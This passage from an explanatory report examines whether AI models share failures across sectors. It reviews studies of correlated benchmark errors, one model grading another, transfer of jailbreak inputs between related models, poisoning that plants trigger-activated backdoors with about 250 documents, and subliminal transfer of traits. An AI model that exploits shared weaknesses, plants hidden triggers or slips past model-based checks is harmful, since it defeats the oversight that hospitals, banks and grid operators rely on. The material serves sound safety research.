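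Nagaraj and Lee chose all their parameters for illustration and took none from a real deployment or market. The 39 percent figure describes an invented network and is not a forecast for banks. Their simulations match their formulas closely, but this mainly confirms the algebra, because the simulations use the same assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee call the probability of a common shock the hardest quantity to estimate, because there may have been only one such event or none.

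### The case for sharing

Hedden and Raghavan, a philosopher and a computer scientist at MIT, give the fullest defence of monoculture, though Raghavan also helped prove the theorem against it. They examine three kinds of objection, mainly in hiring. They reject the objections about exclusion and agency, and partly accept those about information.

The best-known objection is about exclusion. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) describe screening algorithms as bottlenecks in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, and worry that similar algorithms will shut the same people out of many opportunities. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms firms use. A runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. With three candidates, two single-job firms and random rankings, each candidate is jobless a third of the time whether or not the firms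 share a ranking. A shared algorithm with an extreme bias could shut out a whole social group, but separate algorithms can also leave a group jobless, even if none of them ranks all its members last.

One objection about agency is that a single algorithm might leave applicants little room to improve their chances. An opposing objection is that it might give them one obvious target to game. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm takes account of new qualifications, and that using a variety of algorithms favours people who can afford to send many applications. They find no general advantage for either arrangement.

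They take the objections about information more seriously. Several independent judgements contain more information than one, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem. Separate algorithms may also discover more over time. An algorithm that always recommends whatever has done best so far can abandon a good option after a few unlucky results, and if everyone uses it, nobody tries that option again. In a simple model of such learning, Hedden and Raghavan proved that users who share all their information are more likely in the long run to misidentify the better of two options than users split into separate groups.

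They accept these objections provided the shared algorithm is only as good as each separate one. The 2021 theorem goes slightly further by showing that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is a little better than the alternatives, but they describe that harm as modest and limited to particular conditions. Separate algorithms also make overlapping errors in practice, which reduces the benefit of variety. In a competitive market, a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

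Firms can also share an ensemble, which combines the judgements of many algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people. Firms with separate algorithms did nearly as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building such an ensemble may be impractical.

Sharing one model also has practical benefits. Some researchers note that bias may be easier to find and remove when results depend on one algorithm than on many. The same reasoning applies to other defects. Testers can concentrate on one model, reports from every customer can reach the same engineers, and one repair can protect everyone who uses the provider's service. With ten separate systems, ten teams have to find and fix their own faults, and the slowest team's customers stay exposed the longest. But someone has to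 notice a defect in the shared model before it can be repaired, and an update sent to everyone can also introduce a new fault.

### From hiring to infrastructure

Much of the defence depends on jobs being scarce and each person taking only one. If two firms agree on the best candidate, one of them has to hire someone else, which limits how many people a shared algorithm can exclude. Critical services have no such limit, because one bad update can disable a hospital's assistant and a bank's at the same time. Hedden and Raghavan recognise the difference, giving the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more people. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future research.

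The harms also differ in how much timing matters. An applicant whom the same algorithm rejects at twenty firms is no better off if the rejections are spread over a year. For critical services, spreading the failures out can prevent most of the damage. A city can cope with a hospital's computer failure in March and a bank's in June more easily than with both on one night. Evidence that a shared model repeatedly rejects the same people shows that its errors recur across the organizations using it, but doesn't show whether services will fail at the same time.

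Market pressure to use different models is also weaker across sectors. A firm can profit from spotting a candidate whom its rivals' algorithm missed, but a hospital earns nothing extra by using a different model from the local power company, and it may not know which model the power company uses. Combining several models in an ensemble can correct errors that only some of them make, but if every sector reaches the ensemble through one provider, an outage there still stops them all.

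The externality argument applies better here because it only requires harm to grow faster than the number of failures. In the ten-sector example, where emergency teams can make up for two failures, a shared model has to fail nearly 700 times less often than each of ten independent systems to do no more damage on average. Sharing a model adds less harm when separately chosen models would often fail together anyway. If a tenth of the separate systems' failures already come from a common cause, the shared model only has to fail about ten times less often.

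## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

If a hospital and the local bank use different models, the protection this provides depends on how often the two models fail together. Researchers have not measured this in working services, but they have given many models the same questions and compared the mistakes. Models from competing companies make mistakes on the same questions far more often than chance would predict, though it is less clear how much of the overlap comes from shared training and how much from questions that are hard for all models.

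### Early tests on systems with shared parts

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared parts fail the same people. They divided the observed rate of shared failures by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each misjudge 10 percent of people, and their failures are independent, they would both misjudge the same person 1 percent of the time. If they both misjudge the same 3 percent of people, the ratio is 3.

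In one experiment, researchers trained simple models on German credit records and US census data. Some models learned from exactly the same records, and others from separate records drawn at random from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, but the models that shared records generally failed the same people more often.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether image classifiers fail together more when they share a foundation model. They built some classifiers on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and trained others from scratch on photographs of celebrities. The classifiers trained from scratch failed together more, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suspected that these classifiers had all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training data gave some protection. Sharing a broadly trained model may therefore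 cause fewer joint failures than training several models on the same narrow data.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They used output recorded from 2020 to 2022 to compare three competing systems on each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, reading emotions in faces and recognising spoken commands. On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On a set of spoken digits, for example, the systems were wrong on 22, 26 and 47 percent of recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7 percent of recordings, but all three were wrong on 12.9 percent.

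Improvements to individual products did little to reduce the errors that all three systems shared. When one system improved, only about 10 percent of its corrections were on items that both rivals had also got wrong, although such items made up 27 percent of the errors it could have corrected. On one set of reviews, Amazon's system corrected 78 mistakes that it shared with both rivals but introduced 78 new shared ones.

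Models make some of the same mistakes because some cases are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. Toups and colleagues found that the three systems failed together more often on faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, though all three also failed on some faces that nearly everyone read the same way. They also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. On lesions that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together no more often than expected by chance.

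The dermatologists' mistakes overlapped even more than the models' did, so replacing an AI system with a human expert does not guarantee independent mistakes. But the models' excess of joint failures was largest on the darkest skin, a pattern the dermatologists did not show. The difficulty of the cases for people therefore does not fully explain the models' shared mistakes.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

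*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for each pair of models, how often both chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, which publish models' answers to standard tests. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

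When two models both answered a Hugging Face question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance. The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options and the HELM questions had four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM.

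Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies. On HELM, agreement was about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher, more than twice the effect of sharing a company. Organisations that each buy the best model they can find may therefore end up with models that make especially similar mistakes, even if they buy from different companies.

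The benefit of switching to another company's model varies with the task. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The gap was smaller on general-knowledge questions, with correlations of about 0.8 within families and 0.6 to 0.7 between them. Chen, using a different correlation measure, found almost no gap on a hard general test (0.40 compared with 0.38). Choosing a different company also doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

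A comparison with random guessing probably overstates how much the models have in common. Exam writers often choose wrong options that look plausible, so two students who have never met may pick the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may tend to choose them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions, simply because both are usually right. Their measure therefore takes the agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides it by the most there could be:

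(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Goel and colleagues used a measure of similarity that treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they concluded that question difficulty was not a major cause of the trend.

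Both studies drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so they support each other less than they seem to. Goel and colleagues' measure also assumes that independent models, when they answer incorrectly, are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

Tieman and Markou (2026) dropped that assumption in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They asked 38 models the questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. After they corrected for this, pairs still failed together more often than expected, on average. The correction may also remove too much. If all 38 models had learned the same falsehood from the internet, the calculation would discount it as a tempting answer.

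Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models fail together. A file compressor saves space by reusing repeated patterns, so two texts that compress well together have patterns in common. They compressed the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and adjusted for how often each character appeared. On a scale where 0 means no more joint failure than expected and 1 is the maximum, the pairs most similar by this measure scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. The association with compression was modest (rank correlation −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning), but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. A buyer could run this test without access to a model's weights or training data.

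On multiple-choice tests, a preference for particular answer letters can also look like a shared gap in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions depended on the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a letter preference. When Ali rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. It depended on one very small model, and only a weaker pattern remained without that model. Letter preferences are unlikely to explain the agreement among the most accurate models, which have less need to guess.

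### When one model checks another

Shared mistakes matter most directly when an organisation uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were incorrect.

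Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a large Llama model from Meta 67 percent. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, and they note that proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

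Shared mistakes could weaken a safeguard that uses one model to check another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's AI assistant and its checker are each wrong on 10 percent of cases, and that each case has one right answer and three wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, so the checker misses the error in about 0.33 percent of cases. If they are instead both wrong on the same 5 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the checker misses the error in 3 percent of cases, nine times as many. The 60 percent matches Kim and colleagues' average for HELM, but that average does not measure how often two models are both wrong.

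### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also tested the theory of monoculture in hiring, using 20 models to score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In the first simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When all the firms used the same model, 75 percent of applicants got no interviews. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would get none (0.75²⁰). With 20 different models, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain all of these rejections.

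In the second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms shared a model, because they had more offers to choose from. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this disadvantage.

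These benefits to applicants arise because jobs are scarce, as in Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture. The exclusion result is more relevant to critical services. If a patient's unusual record confuses every model, a second opinion from another model doesn't help, and no other patient benefits from the mistake.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Comparing models in pairs cannot establish how often a whole group fails together, so Chen directly measured the co-failure rate β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, across 67 models from 21 providers. The study also covered three ways of combining models. A router chooses which model should answer each question, a vote takes the most popular answer, and a cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the first model's confidence seems low. Chen proved that none of these methods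 can be right more than 1 − β of the time, because each returns an answer that one of the models gave and so is wrong whenever they all are.

The table gives the number of questions that every model in the group got wrong.

| Task | Models | Questions all models missed | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
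| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to about 3%) |

On the first set of mathematics problems, the best single model answered 83.6 percent correctly. Even a perfect router could have raised this only to 94.8 percent. In a smaller test with 15 models, the routers Chen built gained almost nothing over the best model, because a question's wording did little to predict which model would get it right.

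A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the AI models would miss the same 2.3 percent of questions in the first mathematics set. The observed figure was 5.2 percent. For programming, the observed rate was 1.7 times the prediction. Chen also drew random groups of different sizes from the 67 models and compared their joint failures with a simpler prediction. The observed rate matched the prediction for pairs but was about 2.5 times the prediction for the full group. This fits the common-cause account, in which nearly every model fails on the same few questions.

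The science results suggest that the answer format matters. Chen removed the options from multiple-choice questions and asked for free-text answers. Among models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 percent, and some questions were missed by every model, when none had been before. A model that does not know the answer may still pick the right option by luck, and with dozens of models at least one probably will. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide joint failures that would appear in open-ended work such as writing a summary.

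All of these estimates rest on small counts. The science result also depends on how many of the five AI judges must approve an answer for it to count as right. It falls to 3 of 79 questions if one judge is enough, and rises to 19 if all five must approve. A mistake in an answer key would make every model appear wrong on that question, and a handful of such mistakes would matter among 17 questions.

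β also depends on which models are included. Adding a weak model cannot raise it, because an extra model cannot increase the number of questions that all of them miss, but leaving out strong models can. Chen excluded "thinking" variants, which reason at length before answering and might have solved some of the 17 problems. Newer models might solve more of them.

### Why a medical test gave a different result

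Turkmen and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about pairwise correlations. They turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 yes-or-no items and gave them to 12 AI models. The average correlation was 0.55 on their statistical model's underlying scale. A statistical model fitted only to individual error rates and pairwise correlations closely reproduced how often one, two, three or more AI models were wrong on the same item. It also correctly predicted that it would be rare for nearly all of them to be wrong at once.

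Both studies fitted the same kind of statistical model, so the method is unlikely to explain the difference. The number of AI models probably explains some of it, because the excess that Chen found was small in small groups and grew as models were added. The task may matter even more. If 12 models guessed independently on a yes-or-no item, they would all be wrong only once in 4,096 tries. Guesses on an open-ended mathematics problem are almost never right, so when a problem is too hard for every model, they usually all get it wrong. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because Chen observed few joint failures. Giving the same large group of models the medical questions in both formats would test the effect of format directly.

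Combining models helped only a little, even where pairwise correlations described joint errors well. The best single model was wrong on about 17 percent of the medical items, and the best combination, of five models, was wrong on 16.3 percent.

### Whether people absorb the models' errors

Shared errors could spread further if people who consult different models adopt the same mistaken beliefs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this among forecasters. Spiro asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. At that level of correlation, averaging the three forecasts removes only about 15 percent of the error variance, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent.

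That correlation overstates how far the models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who always say 50 percent would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if every event were a fair coin toss. Part of the 0.77 thus reflects how unpredictable the events were. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes during training, although the correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27 percent of questions that looked most suspicious.

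Spiro tested whether such errors had spread to people by examining 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' estimates, but both were also closer to the truth. After Spiro adjusted for this, no clear effect of the models remained (p = 0.36).

This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Its later forecasts came from early 2023, only a few months after the launch, when few forecasters may have relied on AI. Metaculus users were also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of the three models tested.

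People may also have influenced the models. Before ChatGPT launched, the crowd already tended to overestimate probabilities in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a person and a model may make the same mistake without consulting each other, and a human reviewer may be less independent of the model than a hospital or bank assumes. However, five areas are too few to establish this, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of questions that closed after the launch.

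### From test questions to working services

These tests give every model the same questions, but a hospital and a grid operator rarely ask the same thing. If two models have learned the same false fact about a drug, two hospitals may both make mistakes, but the power grid is unaffected. A failure across sectors would require a more general weakness, such as a tendency to miss the end of a long document or to mishandle news of an unfamiliar event. Counting the questions that models both get wrong does not distinguish these weaknesses from gaps in knowledge of particular subjects.

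The tests also leave out the instructions and documents that vendors add to a model. Because of these additions, two products built on one model could fail on different cases, and products built on different models could fail together if they use the same faulty document. Tieman and Markou, who tested models without such additions, argue that researchers studying AI agents should compare the complete systems.

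Benchmarks also do not record whether or when anyone acts on a wrong answer, so they cannot show whether errors shared by several models would lead to simultaneous accidents. A more realistic test would give several models the records, payment files and incident reports that hospitals, banks and grid operators handle, both in ordinary weeks and in weeks with an unusual event. Researchers could then count the weeks in which the models failed in more than one sector and check whether staff would have caught the errors.

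## Whether models inherit the same weaknesses to attack and bad data

Benchmarks reveal mistakes on questions that weren't chosen to cause them, but an attacker can choose inputs that do. If a model mishandles one input in a billion, ordinary users may never come across it, but an attacker who finds it can send it to a hospital's assistant and a bank's at the same time. For deliberate attacks, how rare such inputs are therefore matters less than how many models each one works on. Researchers have measured how widely an input works mainly by testing whether it gets models to answer harmful requests that their developers trained them to refuse.

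### Why one input can mislead several models

A language model converts each text into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and gives similar numbers to texts it treats as alike. Models trained on similar data may group texts in similar ways. An input that misleads one model because of a flaw in this grouping is likely to mislead any other model with the same flaw.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether inputs that defeat one model also defeat similar models, using 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how similar two models' representations were by checking how closely the models agreed on which of 10,000 harmless instructions were most alike. They gave every model 10,329 hostile inputs and measured how well an input's strength against one model predicted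 its success against another. For pairs with very similar representations, the prediction was never poor. It was also good for some dissimilar pairs, so a buyer can't assume that an unusual model is safe from the same inputs.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, makes the two more likely to share weaknesses to attack. Angell and colleagues trained three models on answers that models from other families had given to 52,000 instructions. Each student's representations moved closer to its teacher's, and attacks that worked on the student then worked better against the teacher. The instructions were all harmless, so imitating ordinary answers was enough to increase the shared weakness.

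Fine-tuning can pass on a weakness more directly, because the developer starts from an existing model's weights and changes them only slightly. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested five fine-tuned versions of each of several models. Inputs that defeated the original model worked significantly better on its fine-tuned versions than inputs taken from unrelated models did. Two vendors who adapt the same downloadable model, one for hospitals and one for banks, may therefore both inherit the same weakness.

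### Systemic adversarial robustness

Developers usually test how often attacks succeed against one model, or how often an input that defeats one model also defeats others. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure for a whole group of models, called systemic adversarial robustness. It is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models in the group. A low value means an attacker needs few inputs relative to the size of the group.

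Suppose four models, A to D, are each tested on the same four hostile inputs, and each fails on exactly one. Their individual scores are identical. The table shows how much the group's robustness can still vary.

| Models that fail on the same input | Most models defeated by one input | Inputs needed to defeat all four | Systemic adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
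| A and B on one input, C and D on another | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All four | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Individual scores can't distinguish any of these groups. Testing the best single input can't distinguish the two middle rows, because that input defeats half the models in both, even though the attacker needs more inputs to defeat the rest in one row than in the other.

The result also depends on what share of the models the inputs must defeat. If A, B and C all fail on one input and D resists everything, a single input defeats three quarters of the group, so the value for that share is 0.25. The value for the whole group is 1, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues assign 1 whenever no set of inputs can reach the target. They therefore calculate the measure for several shares.

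Nobody can try every possible input on real models, so the researchers search for one that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The number of inputs found this way is an upper limit on the number needed, since a better search might find a smaller set. They prove that if each search found the best available input, the count for a group of eight models would be at most about three times the true minimum. The actual searches may miss the best input, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

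The clearest evidence that testing models individually can miss a weakness they share comes from small image classifiers that read handwritten digits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 classifiers of varied design, then trained them further on 240,000 images that a single teacher model had labelled. Attacks on individual classifiers still succeeded about as often as before, but the classifiers now failed in more similar ways, and it took substantially fewer inputs to defeat 85 percent of the group.

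The researchers used two groups of language models. One had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained both groups on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude. The table gives the number of inputs needed to defeat every model in the group, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

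| | Group of eight | Group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.41 | 3.26 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 4.07 | 3.07 |
| After further training on Claude outputs | 3.82 | 1.73 |

Dividing these figures by the number of models in each group gives the group's systemic adversarial robustness, which fell from 0.68 to 0.48 for the group of eight and from 0.54 to 0.29 for the group of six. Defeating half of a group took far fewer inputs. For the group of eight, it took an average of about two before the extra training and 1.4 after it.

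Neither teacher had a consistent effect. Training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs accounted for most of the fall in the group of eight, while training on Claude outputs accounted for most of the fall in the group of six. Because training on Claude outputs always came second, the experiment can't separate Claude's effect from the effect of more training.

Training a group of ten small language models on DeepSeek-R1 outputs also reduced their individual robustness, by 5.3 percent. Their systemic adversarial robustness at an 85 percent share fell by 15 percent and began to fall earlier. Part of this larger drop may simply reflect weaker individual models, since a model that fails on more inputs is easier to include in any attack.

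Any fine-tuning might have this effect, whoever wrote the training data. The researchers could not rule that out because they had no comparison group trained on neutral data. They controlled only for models that already gave a harmful answer to the plain request. The group of six raises a further doubt, because the appendix lists its original models as base models without safety training. Teaching such models to answer questions could make them more likely to give a usable answer to a harmful question, even if they acquired no weakness from the teacher.

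The paper also describes the training inconsistently. The main text describes both groups as learning from both teachers and names Claude Opus 4.6, but the appendix describes one teacher per group and names Opus 4.5. The researchers report the same trend with other search methods, but the counts depend on the method, and a search that happens to work better on the trained models would also produce a fall. The researchers tested only downloadable models, whose internals they could examine. The tests therefore don't establish how many inputs would defeat the commercial services that most organisations use, which have additional filters and monitoring.

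### How few documents can plant a hidden behaviour

An attacker could also reach several models through their training data. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, so a page written to corrupt a model could end up in the data of competing companies. Training on such pages, which researchers call poisoned, can give a model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

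In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a behaviour in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

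The behaviour took hold in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not reliably take hold in any with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, yet the same 250 documents were enough, at 0.00016 percent of their training data. Earlier studies had assumed instead that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

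Souly and colleagues found that success also depended on the number of poisoned examples when they taught models other behaviours. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones were needed.

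A constant number matters for simultaneous failure because one set of documents could affect models of very different sizes if it reached all their training data. Each developer selects and filters web pages differently, and the study did not test whether the documents would get through, because the researchers put them into the data themselves. Anthropic's account of the study says the attacker's main obstacle is getting documents into the data, which is harder than writing enough of them. It may not be very hard, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

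The study also did not test whether a behaviour planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Omitting allergies from patient summaries would be a complex behaviour of this kind, and nobody has shown how many documents it would take to plant it.

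### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who trains a model on another model's outputs can first read them and remove anything suspicious. This may fail because of subliminal learning, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

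Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but its strength varied greatly between models. It was strong in a Qwen model, weaker in Google's Gemma and nearly absent in Mistral's Ministral. In one case, a Qwen student that learned from a teacher primed to favour Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent for a student of an unprimed teacher. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less strongly than numbers did.

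The teacher and student in all these experiments started as copies of the same base model, and this turns out to matter. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named cats in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

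One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link words that have no obvious connection, so a preference for cats also makes the model more likely to produce certain numbers. A student model with the same links picks up the preference when it learns to copy the numbers. A different base model would have different links, so training it on those numbers would have little effect on its preference for cats.

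Preferences cross between model families more easily when the teacher writes ordinary text, but the cause may simply be clues left in the text, which a student of any family could learn from. Feng and colleagues examined a published set of answers that pass on a liking for Catholicism. Its creators had filtered out every reference to the religion they could detect, but about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence".

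Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the model's original weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues replied that Nief's team had used the same learning rate (which controls how far each training step changes the model) for add-ons of every size. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons passed on the preference most strongly. Training all the weights also passed it on when they used 500,000 examples instead of 10,000.

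This reply does not refute another of Nief and colleagues' findings. They trained a Qwen student to prefer wolves, and it named wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it named wolves in 13 percent, compared with 9 percent before the training. Feng and colleagues used the same instructions in training and testing, so their results don't show whether changing them matters. Vendors usually write their own standing instructions for a product, and these might suppress an inherited trait without the vendor knowing.

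Most of these experiments concern trivial preferences, but Feng and colleagues also repeated one with a hidden trigger. The teacher model answered in French whenever a question contained a female name, and a student model built from the same base model learned to do the same from number sequences alone. The trigger transferred most strongly with fairly small add-ons, less strongly with large ones, and not at all when training changed all the weights.

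Subliminal learning is therefore a plausible way for a hidden flaw to spread among products that different vendors build from one downloadable model. It probably explains little of the fall in systemic adversarial robustness described earlier, because the student models in that work had different base models from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. Angell and colleagues' finding that imitating harmless answers makes models more alike is a more plausible explanation.

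### What an attacker would still need

An attacker with an input that defeats many models would still need a way to use it against a hospital or a power grid. In the harmful-request tests, the attacker types the input and reads the answer. To damage a critical service, an attacker would usually have to get the text into a system that someone else operates, for example in a document that the assistant retrieves, and make the output wrong in a way that serves the attack. The text would also have to work despite each vendor's instructions and filters, which the laboratory tests left out. A planted trigger phrase would let the attacker choose when the models fail, but the phrase would still have to reach every target.

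A person or an automatic process would then have to act on the output. In Thapa and colleagues' electricity-grid scenario, the operator does so, and other tools may then reuse the same wrong information. An attacker can do less through an assistant that can only make suggestions than through one that can operate equipment. Finally, the damage would have to occur in several sectors before staff switched to a fallback or the provider blocked the input for all its customers.

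A shared weakness makes only one of these steps common to all the targets. Suppose an attack on a sector has to reach the model, mislead it, get someone to act and outlast the fallback, and that each step has a 50 percent chance of success (an invented figure). If two sectors use models with unrelated weaknesses and all the steps are independent, the attack succeeds in both with probability (0.5⁴)², or 1 in 256. If both models have the same weakness, the attacker has to find it only once, and the probability is 0.5 × (0.5³)², or 1 in 128.

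The shared weakness only doubles the risk in this case because the models were already easy to mislead. If the chance of misleading a model were 1 percent, a shared weakness would raise the probability of success in both sectors from 1 in 640,000 to 1 in 6,400, a factor of 100. So as developers make individual models harder to mislead, shared weaknesses account for more of the remaining risk. A weakness can also disrupt several sectors without an attack if its discovery leads to the model's withdrawal, as a reported safeguard flaw did in June 2026.

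## Quality faults that reached many users of one model

In August and September 2025, three engineering faults made Anthropic's Claude models give some users worse answers while the service appeared to work normally. No attacker was involved. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the fullest public account of such silent degradation. It traces each fault and gives figures for its spread.

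Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own service and two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic wants answers to be equally good everywhere, so its engineers have to check every change to the software that runs the models on each chip and platform.

### The three faults

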